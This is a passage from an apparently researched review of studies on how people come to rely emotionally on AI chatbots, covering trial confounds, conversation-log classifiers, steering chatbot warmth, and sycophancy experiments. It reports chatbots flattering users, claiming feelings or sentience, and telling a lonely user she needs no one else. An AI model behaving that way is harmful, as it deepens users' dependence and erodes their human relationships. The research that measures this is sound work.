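Lonelier people may also have used the chatbot more from the start. Controlling for the first loneliness score removes only part of this difference because the score contains error. If two people both score 2.5 before the study, the one who later uses the chatbot more is likely to be slightly lonelier than her score showed. She will therefore tend to score higher on the final questionnaire, even if her loneliness has not changed.

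A fairly weak link between loneliness and use could produce the trial's result even if chatbots made no one lonelier. This example assumes that nobody's loneliness changes during the month, that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and that use correlates at 0.2 with people's real loneliness. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.77, a regression that controls for the first score would then give a coefficient of about 0.03 for use, the same as in the March version. These assumptions are invented and may be wrong.

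Events during the study could have the same effect, and a questionnaire given beforehand could not correct for them. If a breakup or a lost job affected one participant in ten, raising their loneliness by 0.4 points and their daily use by 0.8 standard deviations, the resulting slope would be about 0.03 again. This is the share of people affected times the share unaffected times the two increases (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8).

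Loneliness and chatbot use may also influence each other, as the 12-month survey in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* suggests. Its waves were four months apart, according to Hedrih (2026), who also reports that the researchers were cautious about drawing strong conclusions. A breakup between waves could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, so the order of the waves can't establish causation either.

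The trial has one partly random source of extra minutes, because people with the engaging voice talked 1.81 minutes longer than people who typed. If extra minutes cause harm, the engaging-voice group should have ended up slightly worse off, unless something else about the voice helped them. The revised abstract reports no significant difference, but with a standard deviation of three minutes and the March coefficient of 0.03, the expected difference in loneliness would be only about 0.02 points.

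With 327 people in each mode, a standard deviation of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and last scores, the standard error of the difference in loneliness is about 0.036 points. A trial of this size would usually detect a difference of 0.10 points but would nearly always miss one of 0.02. The lack of a significant effect is therefore good evidence against large differences between text and voice in these conditions, but weak evidence about whether a few extra minutes of use do slight harm.

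To test whether use causes harm, researchers could ask some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for twenty. They should compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instructions, because excluding them would again let people's own choices about use affect the comparison.

### Trust and social attraction at the end of the study

In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues also associate higher trust and social attraction with more dependence and more problematic use. Social attraction means liking the chatbot as company, the way one might like a potential friend.

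Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it in the final survey, after four weeks of use, although the abstract calls these characteristics of individuals, which makes them sound like traits people brought to the study. Someone who now thinks of the chatbot as a friend may have started out friendly towards machines, or may have come to feel that way through twenty-eight pleasant conversations. If the ratings reflect an existing trait, a company could perhaps identify people at risk before they begin, but if they result from using the chatbot, they can't serve as an early warning.

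Social attraction also overlaps with the dependence scale. A person who would miss talking to the chatbot will probably agree that it is good company, so the two scores would rise together even if neither caused the other. Problematic use overlaps less with social attraction, because people can like a chatbot without neglecting other activities for it. An association between social attraction and later problematic use would therefore be more informative, but researchers would have to measure social attraction first.

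### The missing control group and other limits

Participants were on average less lonely after the study than before it, according to the research team's account of the March results. But every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the control group became less lonely without using a chatbot. The satisfaction of keeping up a daily task could have had a similar effect in this trial.

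The lack of a group that used no chatbot matters less for the trial's original question, whether one kind of chatbot affects people differently from another, because the trial could compare people who typed with people who spoke. It matters a great deal for the question most readers care about, whether chatbots make people lonelier. If the chatbot had made all nine groups better or worse by the same amount, comparing them would still show no effect.

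Adding a control group would also require deciding what its members should do. If they did nothing, a better result in the chatbot groups might come from having a daily activity rather than from the conversation. The student experiment described by UBC News reduced this problem by having its comparison group write one journal sentence a day. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a blog post by benmtappin, argues that whether chatbots help or harm people depends on what they would otherwise have done. For example, a chat might help Nora if it replaces an hour of scrolling through the news, but harm her if it replaces a call to her sister.

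The low starting scores also limit the trial. Dependence started at an average of 1.45. If the lowest possible rating is 1, a participant who rated five of the nine items 1 and the other four one step higher would score 1.44. Problematic use started even lower, at 1.20. Many participants must have been at or near the bottom of both scales, so their scores could hardly fall even if a chatbot reduced their dependence. This floor effect makes it harder to show that one mode reduces dependence more than another, so the lack of a difference between modes is less informative for these two outcomes than for loneliness.

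Some participants may have been at risk even though the averages were low. If dependence rises by 0.10 points on average, every participant may have become very slightly more dependent, or the scores of 49 of the 981 may have risen by two points while everybody else's stayed the same. Few people would worry about the first case, but in the second, one participant in twenty would have become substantially more dependent. The average can't distinguish the two cases, but a trial could by recruiting people who already feel that they need a chatbot. It would then need to take far more care with their safety.

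Participants received $100, or about $40 an hour for the average two and a half hours of conversation, not counting time spent on questionnaires. Many probably came back each day for the money, which would help explain why average daily use was so close to five minutes. Payment has the advantage of attracting people with no strong feelings about chatbots, whom a survey of companion-app fans would miss. But the results may not apply well to people who open Replika every night because they want to.

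The word "voluntarily" in the revised abstract also describes only part of people's use, because they were required to talk for five minutes every day. Someone who talked for 15 minutes chose only the last ten, and someone who averaged one minute did not complete the task, perhaps because she was busy with friends. Both contribute to the association between use and worse outcomes, so part of it may reflect how fully people followed instructions. An analysis limited to minutes beyond the fifth would come closer to measuring voluntary use, although people would still have their own reasons for talking longer.

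Four weeks may also be too short to detect the harm that most worries researchers. A person could rely on a chatbot for months before she stops calling her friends, and the Lubben scale, which asks about monthly contact, would register the change late. The revised abstract presents the results as raising, not answering, questions about how artificial companions affect human connections.

But a short study can find effects if it is large enough. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a later four-week experiment by CESifo, an economic research network based in Munich. The experiment followed more than 12,000 French adults and found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. An otherwise similar study with about twelve times as many people as the OpenAI–MIT trial would have a margin of error about three and a half times smaller. It could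 detect differences in loneliness of about 0.03 points, which the OpenAI–MIT trial would usually have missed.

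## What conversation logs can show about reliance

Conversation logs cover millions of people who use chatbots because they want to, unlike the paid participants in the OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial. But logs don't include a dependence score, so researchers have to decide which messages count as signs of reliance.

### How a classifier labels a conversation

Phang and colleagues built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that each use a language model to answer a question about a conversation. A separate program first picks out conversations in English. Five broad classifiers then check each conversation as a whole for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and potential dependence. The other twenty each look for something more specific and belong to one or more of the broad classifiers. A specific classifier runs only if at least one of its broad classifiers gives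 a positive result. Otherwise, its answer is recorded as "no". This saves a lot of computing, since many conversations have little emotional content.

Twelve of the specific classifiers check the user's messages for behavior such as asking for comfort or expressing distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Six check the chatbot's messages for behavior such as using pet names or claiming to be sentient. Two check exchanges between the user and the chatbot, such as one in which they settle on a title like "girlfriend". The language model receives one message at a time, with the earlier conversation as context, and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". The model is instructed to disregard fiction that the user wants help writing, and may answer "no" if a message is extremely short. A single "yes" marks the whole conversation as positive.

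Suppose Nora tells the chatbot that she is dreading tomorrow, asks it to keep her company, and then asks for a pasta recipe. At least one broad classifier should give a positive result, and the specific classifier for seeking support should then pick out her request for company. The whole conversation, including the recipe request, then counts as support-seeking. But if she remarks in the middle of a long tax question that the chatbot is easier to talk to than her sister, the broad classifiers may detect nothing emotional, in which case the program would never check whether she prefers the chatbot to people.

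A user's score is the share of their conversations that are positive, so it also depends on how often they start a new one. If Nora starts a new conversation every night and seeks support on 6 nights out of 30, she scores 20%. If she says the same things in one continuous conversation, she scores 100%.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about users, not as precise labels for individual conversations. Their main study of ChatGPT users used a simpler version, in which the language model classified each conversation as a whole instead of message by message.

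### False alarms in long conversations

Labeling a conversation emotional when a classifier answers "yes" for a single message makes long conversations look more emotional. If the classifier wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of neutral messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" rises with the number of neutral messages.

| Messages checked | Chance of at least one false "yes" |
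|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could score higher than light users even if they were no more emotional. To correct for this, Phang and colleagues calculate how often a random sample of K messages from the conversation would include at least one positive message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number of positive ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. K is the length of a standard conversation, and shorter conversations keep a score of 1 or 0. If K is 5, a conversation of 50 messages scores 0.10 with one positive message and 0.93 with 20. With the error rate above, neutral conversations of 5, 20 and 50 messages would all average 0.049, so the correction removes the bias.

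The correction also reduces the weight of rare but serious messages. A man who writes once in 50 messages that he can't cope without the chatbot would score 0.10, the same as someone with one false alarm. When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial's conversations, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern was similar. They report uncorrected scores elsewhere. The correction can't be applied to the simpler version, which gives only one answer per conversation, even though a longer transcript may still give the language model more chances to find something.

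### Heavy voice users over three months

The main study produced about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. The figure of "nearly 40 million" interactions in OpenAI's joint post with the MIT Media Lab probably refers to these classifications. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, attached to an internal user number. This protected users' privacy, but it also prevented anyone from checking a surprising label against the conversation.

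The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day joined the heavy-user group for the rest of the study. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of voice users. For a closer analysis, they followed the roughly 6,000 heavy users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English over three months. They classified only voice conversations, so they would have missed the emotional use of someone who typed about her troubles and used voice for recipes.

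Heavy users triggered every classifier at a higher rate than the comparison group, and some at more than twice the rate. But most heavy users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of them produced most of the cues, and a few of these users triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is a poor sign of emotional use in any one person, since someone could also reach the top 1,000 by practising Spanish aloud all afternoon.

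The survey showed smaller differences. It received 2,333 replies from the comparison group and 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. The comparison group reported relying on ChatGPT slightly more than heavy users did for finding information and casual conversation.

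To measure change over time, the researchers looked at the roughly half of heavy users who had at least 14 days of use. Affective cues became less frequent or stayed about the same for most of them, but became more frequent for a small number. How users were selected could explain some of the declines. If Nora talked to ChatGPT for five hours the day after a breakup, she would enter the study when she was most upset, and her later conversations would probably be calmer. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting users this way may bias what they observed.

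Some of the increases could be due to chance. Suppose a user has three conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 20% chance of containing a cue. The slope of a line fitted to the daily share of her conversations that contain a cue would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points a day. About one in six such users would seem to rise by 20 points or more over the two weeks, and just as many would seem to fall by that much, although none of them had changed. Rising lines are evidence of growing reliance only if more users have them than chance would produce.

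### Whether the labels match what people report

Phang and colleagues could compare the classifiers' labels with survey answers for only about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations. Affective cues were also more common among people who expected to be upset if the chatbot changed. The classifiers therefore seem to detect real differences in how people see ChatGPT, but these group averages can't show whether they label a particular person correctly.

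The trial's conversation logs can be compared with established questionnaires. In Phang and colleagues' March 2025 analysis, participants who were lonelier at the start had more affective cues in their conversations, and those with more social contact had fewer. Early scores on emotional dependence and problematic use showed no similar pattern. The cues may therefore mostly reflect loneliness, which would make it hard to detect dependence from logs. But the floor effect on the dependence and problematic use scales also makes a relationship harder to find.

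*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared chat transcripts with users' well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions averaging about 100 messages each. One language model summarised each session, and another judged from the summary whether the user was seeking companionship. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with 93% of these judgements on average. The researchers also asked people about their use, and the estimates varied widely.

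| Evidence of companionship use | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% |
| Described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% |
| Donated at least one companionship session | 92.9% |

The last figure is high partly because a donor needs only one companionship session to be counted. Donors shared about 20 sessions each, so even if only one session in eight were about companionship, roughly 93% of donors would have at least one. The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who hadn't chosen companionship as their main reason had such a session. If both percentages refer to all donors, about 86% of donors must have chosen companionship, which seems unlikely given the 11.8% in the full sample. One of the figures may be wrong or refer to a different group.

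A larger share of companionship sessions was associated with lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09), as were both self-reported measures of companionship. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for possible differences between donors and other users by modeling who was likely to donate. But donors also chose which chats to share, and the model can't account for intimate conversations they withheld out of embarrassment.

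The association was stronger among more intensive users only when the researchers measured companionship by people's main reason for using chatbots. It did not differ significantly with intensity when they measured companionship from transcripts or from people's descriptions. The transcripts therefore support the basic association but not the claim that companionship use is worse when it is intensive, although 237 donors may be too few to detect such a difference.

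Low well-being could also be the reason people sought companionship from a chatbot. Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. Some of these users were probably unhappy before they started using the app.

Another difficulty is that people on Character.AI often act out stories. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of donated sessions, and the researchers note that it can look like companionship without being part of a continuing relationship. Someone who plays a romantic role for one evening may not be attached to the chatbot.

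When Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again a year later, they used people's descriptions of their chatbot use instead of transcripts. Among the 331 who had kept using chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the share categorized as "supportive companion" rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, while more people described several kinds of use. Some may simply have given fuller descriptions the second time.

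### Why voice looked more emotional on the platform

Phang and colleagues also compared voice with text in a separate set of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers gave positive results 3 to 10 times as often for voice. In the March 2025 analyses of the trial, however, the chatbot's messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice mode, and text users' conversations had more affective cues when averaged across messages, according to OpenAI's joint post.

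Outside the trial, people choose whether to speak or type, and that choice alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that in either mode 30% of personal conversations contain a cue, compared with 1% of practical ones. If 20% of voice conversations are personal but only 2% of text conversations are, the overall rates are:

voice: 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 1% = 6.8%

text: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.6%

Voice conversations would then contain cues about four times as often, even though speaking made nobody more emotional. Phang and colleagues similarly suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. The same person might also talk aloud about a quarrel at home but type a work question at the office. Comparing each user's voice chats with their text chats would remove differences between people, but not between occasions.

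The trial assigned text and voice at random, so self-selection can't explain why a larger share of messages contained cues in text than in voice. Part of the explanation may be how people divide their thoughts into messages. If Nora types four sentences in one message and one of them asks for comfort, 100% of her messages contain a cue, but only 25% do if she speaks each sentence as a separate message. The classifier may also ignore some of the spoken messages because they are so short.

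The number of messages can't fully explain the difference, because Phang and colleagues counted cues by conversation, which makes message count less important, and the text chatbot still showed more cues. The chatbots also had different instructions. The neutral voice had to stay formal and restrain its emotions, so it is no surprise that ordinary ChatGPT used warmer language in text. It is harder to explain why the text chatbot also showed more cues than the engaging voice, which was told to express its feelings. Longer written replies might leave more room for sympathetic phrases.

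Participants may also have felt awkward speaking to a chatbot, since nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Voice could still have a stronger effect on people who choose it because they enjoy it. Voice also seems to change what people talk about. Among participants who could talk about anything, those with the engaging voice were more likely to make small talk. They also made up the largest share of the top tenth of participants by time spent.

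### Posts before and after taking up a companion

Another way to deal with self-selection is to follow people from before they start using a companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* attempts this with Reddit posts instead of chats. The researchers found people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum, and collected everything each of them posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who posted about general chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. The matching accounted for how often people posted, the words they used and how much distress they had already expressed.

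Compared with these groups, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points among Replika users, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. The paper also reports a separate measure of average change for each group. On this measure, loneliness barely rose among Replika users (0.03) but fell in all the comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Most of the estimated increase in loneliness may therefore come from the fall in the comparison groups, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The result for suicidal thoughts depends less on this assumption, because posts expressing them also became more common among Replika users themselves (0.12).

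A first forum post is a poor guide to when someone started using Replika, because they might use it contentedly for a year and go to Reddit only when something goes wrong. The researchers identified users from posts made between January 2023 and February 2025. Replika removed erotic role-play during that period, and some people may have joined the forum because they were upset about it. The researchers assigned comparable dates to people who didn't post about AI, which helps account for seasonal changes but not for an event that affected only Replika users.

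The classifiers' scores could also change because people write about a different subject, even if their mood stays the same. The loneliness classifier was trained to recognize words and phrases typical of a forum for lonely people, and was about 90% accurate on test posts. A post saying that someone no longer feels lonely because Replika keeps them company contains many of those words. People who join a companion forum start writing more about companionship, so their loneliness score could rise even if they felt better. Repeating the analysis without posts from companion forums would show how much this affects the results.

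### Counting conversations, users and replies

Chatbot companies publish their own figures, but they count different things. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges in which people seek things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. The count excludes creative writing and very short role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, so most of the affective ones were about advice or coaching. A single conversation about how to make up with a friend would count as affective, but it would hardly show reliance.

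A share of conversations can't show how many people are involved, and neither can the share of negative Reddit posts after the Replika update. If 100 people had 100 conversations each, and 290 of those 10,000 conversations were affective, three people could account for all 290. Anthropic did not analyse individual users or follow them over time, and it says it has not studied whether affective conversations lead to dependency.

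Anthropic also compared the first three messages people wrote in a conversation with their last three and found that their language became slightly more positive. It did not claim a lasting benefit. People often start by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer terms, so their language could become more positive even if they felt no better.

OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment before its research with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. By October 2025, it was publishing estimates for users rather than conversations. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports an estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations suggesting heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent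 in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts that at more than a million people. If the attachment figure is also weekly, it represents about the same number of people.

Such a small share is hard to measure accurately. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show heightened attachment, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 2,500 people, about 40% of them by mistake, and the estimated share would be 0.25% instead of 0.15%.

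The figure also depends on how OpenAI defines unhealthy attachment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped write that definition, and that the company trains ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it. Exclusive attachment is narrower than habitual emotional reliance, and would exclude a nurse who tells ChatGPT about her shift every evening but wouldn't miss the chatbot if she stopped.

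OpenAI's other figures describe how well ChatGPT responds. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims 65–80% fewer replies that fall short of the behaviour the company wants. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* lists emotional dependence as one of the three areas covered, along with suicide and self-harm, and psychosis or mania. It also reports that acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis and from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide. That would mean 89% and 61% fewer bad replies, both outside the 65–80% range, so the two sets of figures probably come from different conversations.

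OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 has improved at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The same passage reports a reduction of more than 25%, but that figure is for poor replies in mental health emergencies. TechBriefly reports that OpenAI is adding emotional reliance to its models' standard safety tests.

A chatbot can pass such a test without its users becoming any less reliant on it. Suppose Nora tells it that nobody else understands her. An older version replies that she doesn't need anyone else, and a newer one suggests that she call her sister. The newer reply is better, but Nora may need the chatbot as much as before. If the suggestion annoyed her, she might stop confiding such feelings, and the classifiers would then find fewer cues although she was no less dependent.

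The same publication often contains both kinds of measure.

| Measure | Source | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations suggesting heightened attachment | OpenAI | The user |
| Replies that fall short of desired behaviour | OpenAI | The chatbot |
| Affective conversations | Anthropic | The user |
| Resistance to a user's request or statement | Anthropic | The chatbot |
| Seeking support | Phang and colleagues | The user |
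| Using pet names | Phang and colleagues | The chatbot |

Measures of users in conversation logs cover only what they write. To find out whether better replies reduce dependence, a company would have to give some consenting users a version of the chatbot with better replies and others the old version, then ask both groups several weeks later how much they need the chatbot.

Reliance may also be visible only across many conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes work on warning signs that are spread over several messages and hard to recognise individually. It focuses on self-harm and harm to others, but reliance is hard to detect for a similar reason. A user might mention one Friday that she is staying in, the next that her sister has stopped inviting her, and a month later that she is glad to have the evening free to talk. A classifier that scored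 each conversation separately could flag none of them.

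## Experiments that change the chatbot or take it away

A classifier or questionnaire can give consistent results and still not measure reliance. One test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the score moves as expected. If a warm manner makes people attached to a chatbot, people with a warmer chatbot should score higher on attachment. If using AI makes people lonelier, a few weeks without it should lower their loneliness scores.

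### How to set a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that researchers can modify internally. Such a model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

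new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. If one activation is 0.40 and the matching number in v is 0.10, a dose of 0.5 makes it 0.45 and a dose of −1 makes it 0.30. At a dose of 0, the model behaves as usual.

To find v, the researchers generated pairs of replies to the same message. One reply was written to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing interest in the user's life. The other was formal and distant. They then trained v so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

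The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because a user can undo such an instruction by asking for a different manner. In a test with simulated requests of this kind, models that relied on written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points. That test used steering doses of 1.5 and −1.5. The doses in the main trial were all weaker, so they may have been easier to override.

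In a separate study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose increased, with little loss of coherence. But the vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, which reflects how readily it tells users what they want to hear, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5. Flattery could therefore be the reason if people grew more attached to the more relationship-seeking chatbots.

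In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people per dose. They also assigned each person either to discuss personal topics or to debate British policy, and gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the trial, and dropout did not differ between groups.

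### Attachment peaks at a moderate dose

Every Friday, participants rated seven statements about attachment from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues combined these ratings into four measures. The last column shows how much higher people scored with a warm chatbot (a dose of 0.5 or 1) than with a distant one (−0.5 or −1).

| Measure | What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
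| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and acting on what it said | +2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

These averages don't show that attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort some people feel with robots that look almost human. A chatbot that reminisces about a childhood it never had may cause similar discomfort.

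A trial with only one warm chatbot could easily have missed this peak. Testing only doses of 0 and 0.5 would have suggested that more warmth always brings more attachment, while testing only 0 and 1 would have understated how much warmth can increase attachment. The trial tested no other doses between 0 and 1, so the true peak may be somewhat above or below 0.5.

Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate the replies of 100 AI models, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28. If the estimate is right, a company that made a typical chatbot slightly warmer would increase users' attachment, though making it much warmer might not.

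The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy. Part of this difference probably comes from the reliance questions, because people who spent the week debating policy received little advice to act on. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which a constant mismatch between questions and topics can't explain.

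### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After each conversation, participants also rated how engaging they found the chatbot. In the first session, the warm chatbots scored 11 points higher than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people found the warm chatbots less engaging than before and the distant ones more engaging. Perceived understanding also fell by 1.7 points a week over the month.

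Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues relate this to a distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Someone who wants a thing more while liking it less may be developing an unhealthy dependence on it.

However, the rise came mainly in the final week, when the statement about separation meant something different. On the first three Fridays, a participant who was sad that the conversations were over knew they would start again on Monday, but on the fourth Friday they had ended for good. If someone's rating stayed at 40 for three weeks and then jumped to 46.4, a straight line fitted to the four ratings would rise by 1.92 points a week, the same as the reported average. The ratings may therefore show that people minded losing the chatbot permanently, which is a sign of attachment, but not that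 their attachment grew from week to week.

The same problem affects how Kirk and colleagues classified individuals. They found that 23.0% of participants came to like the chatbot less while their separation distress rose, a pattern they treat as a signal of dependency. Some of these people may only have been sad on their last Friday in the study. Comparisons between groups are safer, because everyone's conversations ended at the same point in the study. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm chatbots than with distant ones, and about 9 points more common among people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot than among those who debated policy with a distant one.

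Kirk and colleagues also observed what participants did when told, at the end of the study, that the servers would shut down. They could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, yet 44% chose to do it. Participants who said goodbye had much higher separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). But goodbyes were also fairly common among participants with the most distant chatbot, and the goodbye rate did not differ significantly overall between warm and distant chatbots. Some people may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

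A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. The paper describes people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but that figure is an odds ratio (2.02). Since 44% said goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28% did after one conversation, so people were closer to one and a half times as likely to say goodbye after a month. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

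Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not noticeably change people's emotional or social health compared with a distant one. The researchers combined questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general well-being into two scores. The difference between warm and distant chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06), even though conversation with a warm chatbot temporarily improved mood.

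The OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial also found no significant effects of its assigned conditions, according to the paper's later revision. A chatbot's manner seems to affect people's feelings about the chatbot much more readily than their feelings about their lives.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing flattery on its own. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or were in a group without one. One version of the AI agreed with the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged those views. All three had the same instructions about tone.

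People with the agreeable AI felt more understood by it than people with the neutral AI did, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group.

The agreeable AI also lowered people's satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a friend who sometimes disagrees compares badly with an AI that never does. Researchers would miss this change if they counted only contacts or hours. The study had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs confirmation.

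Scores for feeling understood by an AI rose slightly over three weeks with the agreeable and neutral versions in Ibrahim's trial, but fell over four weeks in Kirk's. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, and their measure also included feeling connected to the AI. The models and topics differed too. Both trials show that a chatbot's behaviour affects the score, but they don't establish how the score changes as people get used to a chatbot.

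In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Outside a trial, then, many people would choose how much their chatbot flatters them, so a survey could not separate the effects of flattery from people's reasons for choosing it.

### Asking people to start using a chatbot

Trials that compare different chatbots can't show what would happen without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Participants completed four surveys over 21 days, each of which included the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups.

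This is weak evidence that Replika has no effect, because each group had fewer than 80 people. A simple comparison of groups this size would miss a difference of 0.30 standard deviations about half the time.

After one and two weeks, the Replika group scored higher than the word-game players on one repeated measure, the desire to connect, at about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 and 1.49. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the score as a wish to connect with other people, but someone looking forward to using Replika could also agree with its three items, which are about wanting someone to talk to, support or company right now.

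People's own accounts of Replika's effects also differed from their scores. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were not significantly different. They may have noticed an improvement that the scale did not detect, or people who liked Replika may have credited it with more than it did.

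Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group who had kept playing. So Replika was not especially habit-forming for people researchers had asked to use it. People who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently.

The French experiment, with more than 12,000 adults, was much more likely to detect small changes. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. Besides the rise in loneliness, the first group became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. Osmonbekov reports that this group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Questions about meals are less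 open to interpretation than questions about feelings, so the agreement between the answers makes the loneliness result more credible.

But the French participants had to start both using an AI and talking about personal matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes prolong brooding, which could also happen with a diary. A journal-keeping comparison group, like the one UBC News describes, would have helped to separate the effect of using an AI from the effect of discussing personal matters every day.

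### Two weeks without AI assistants

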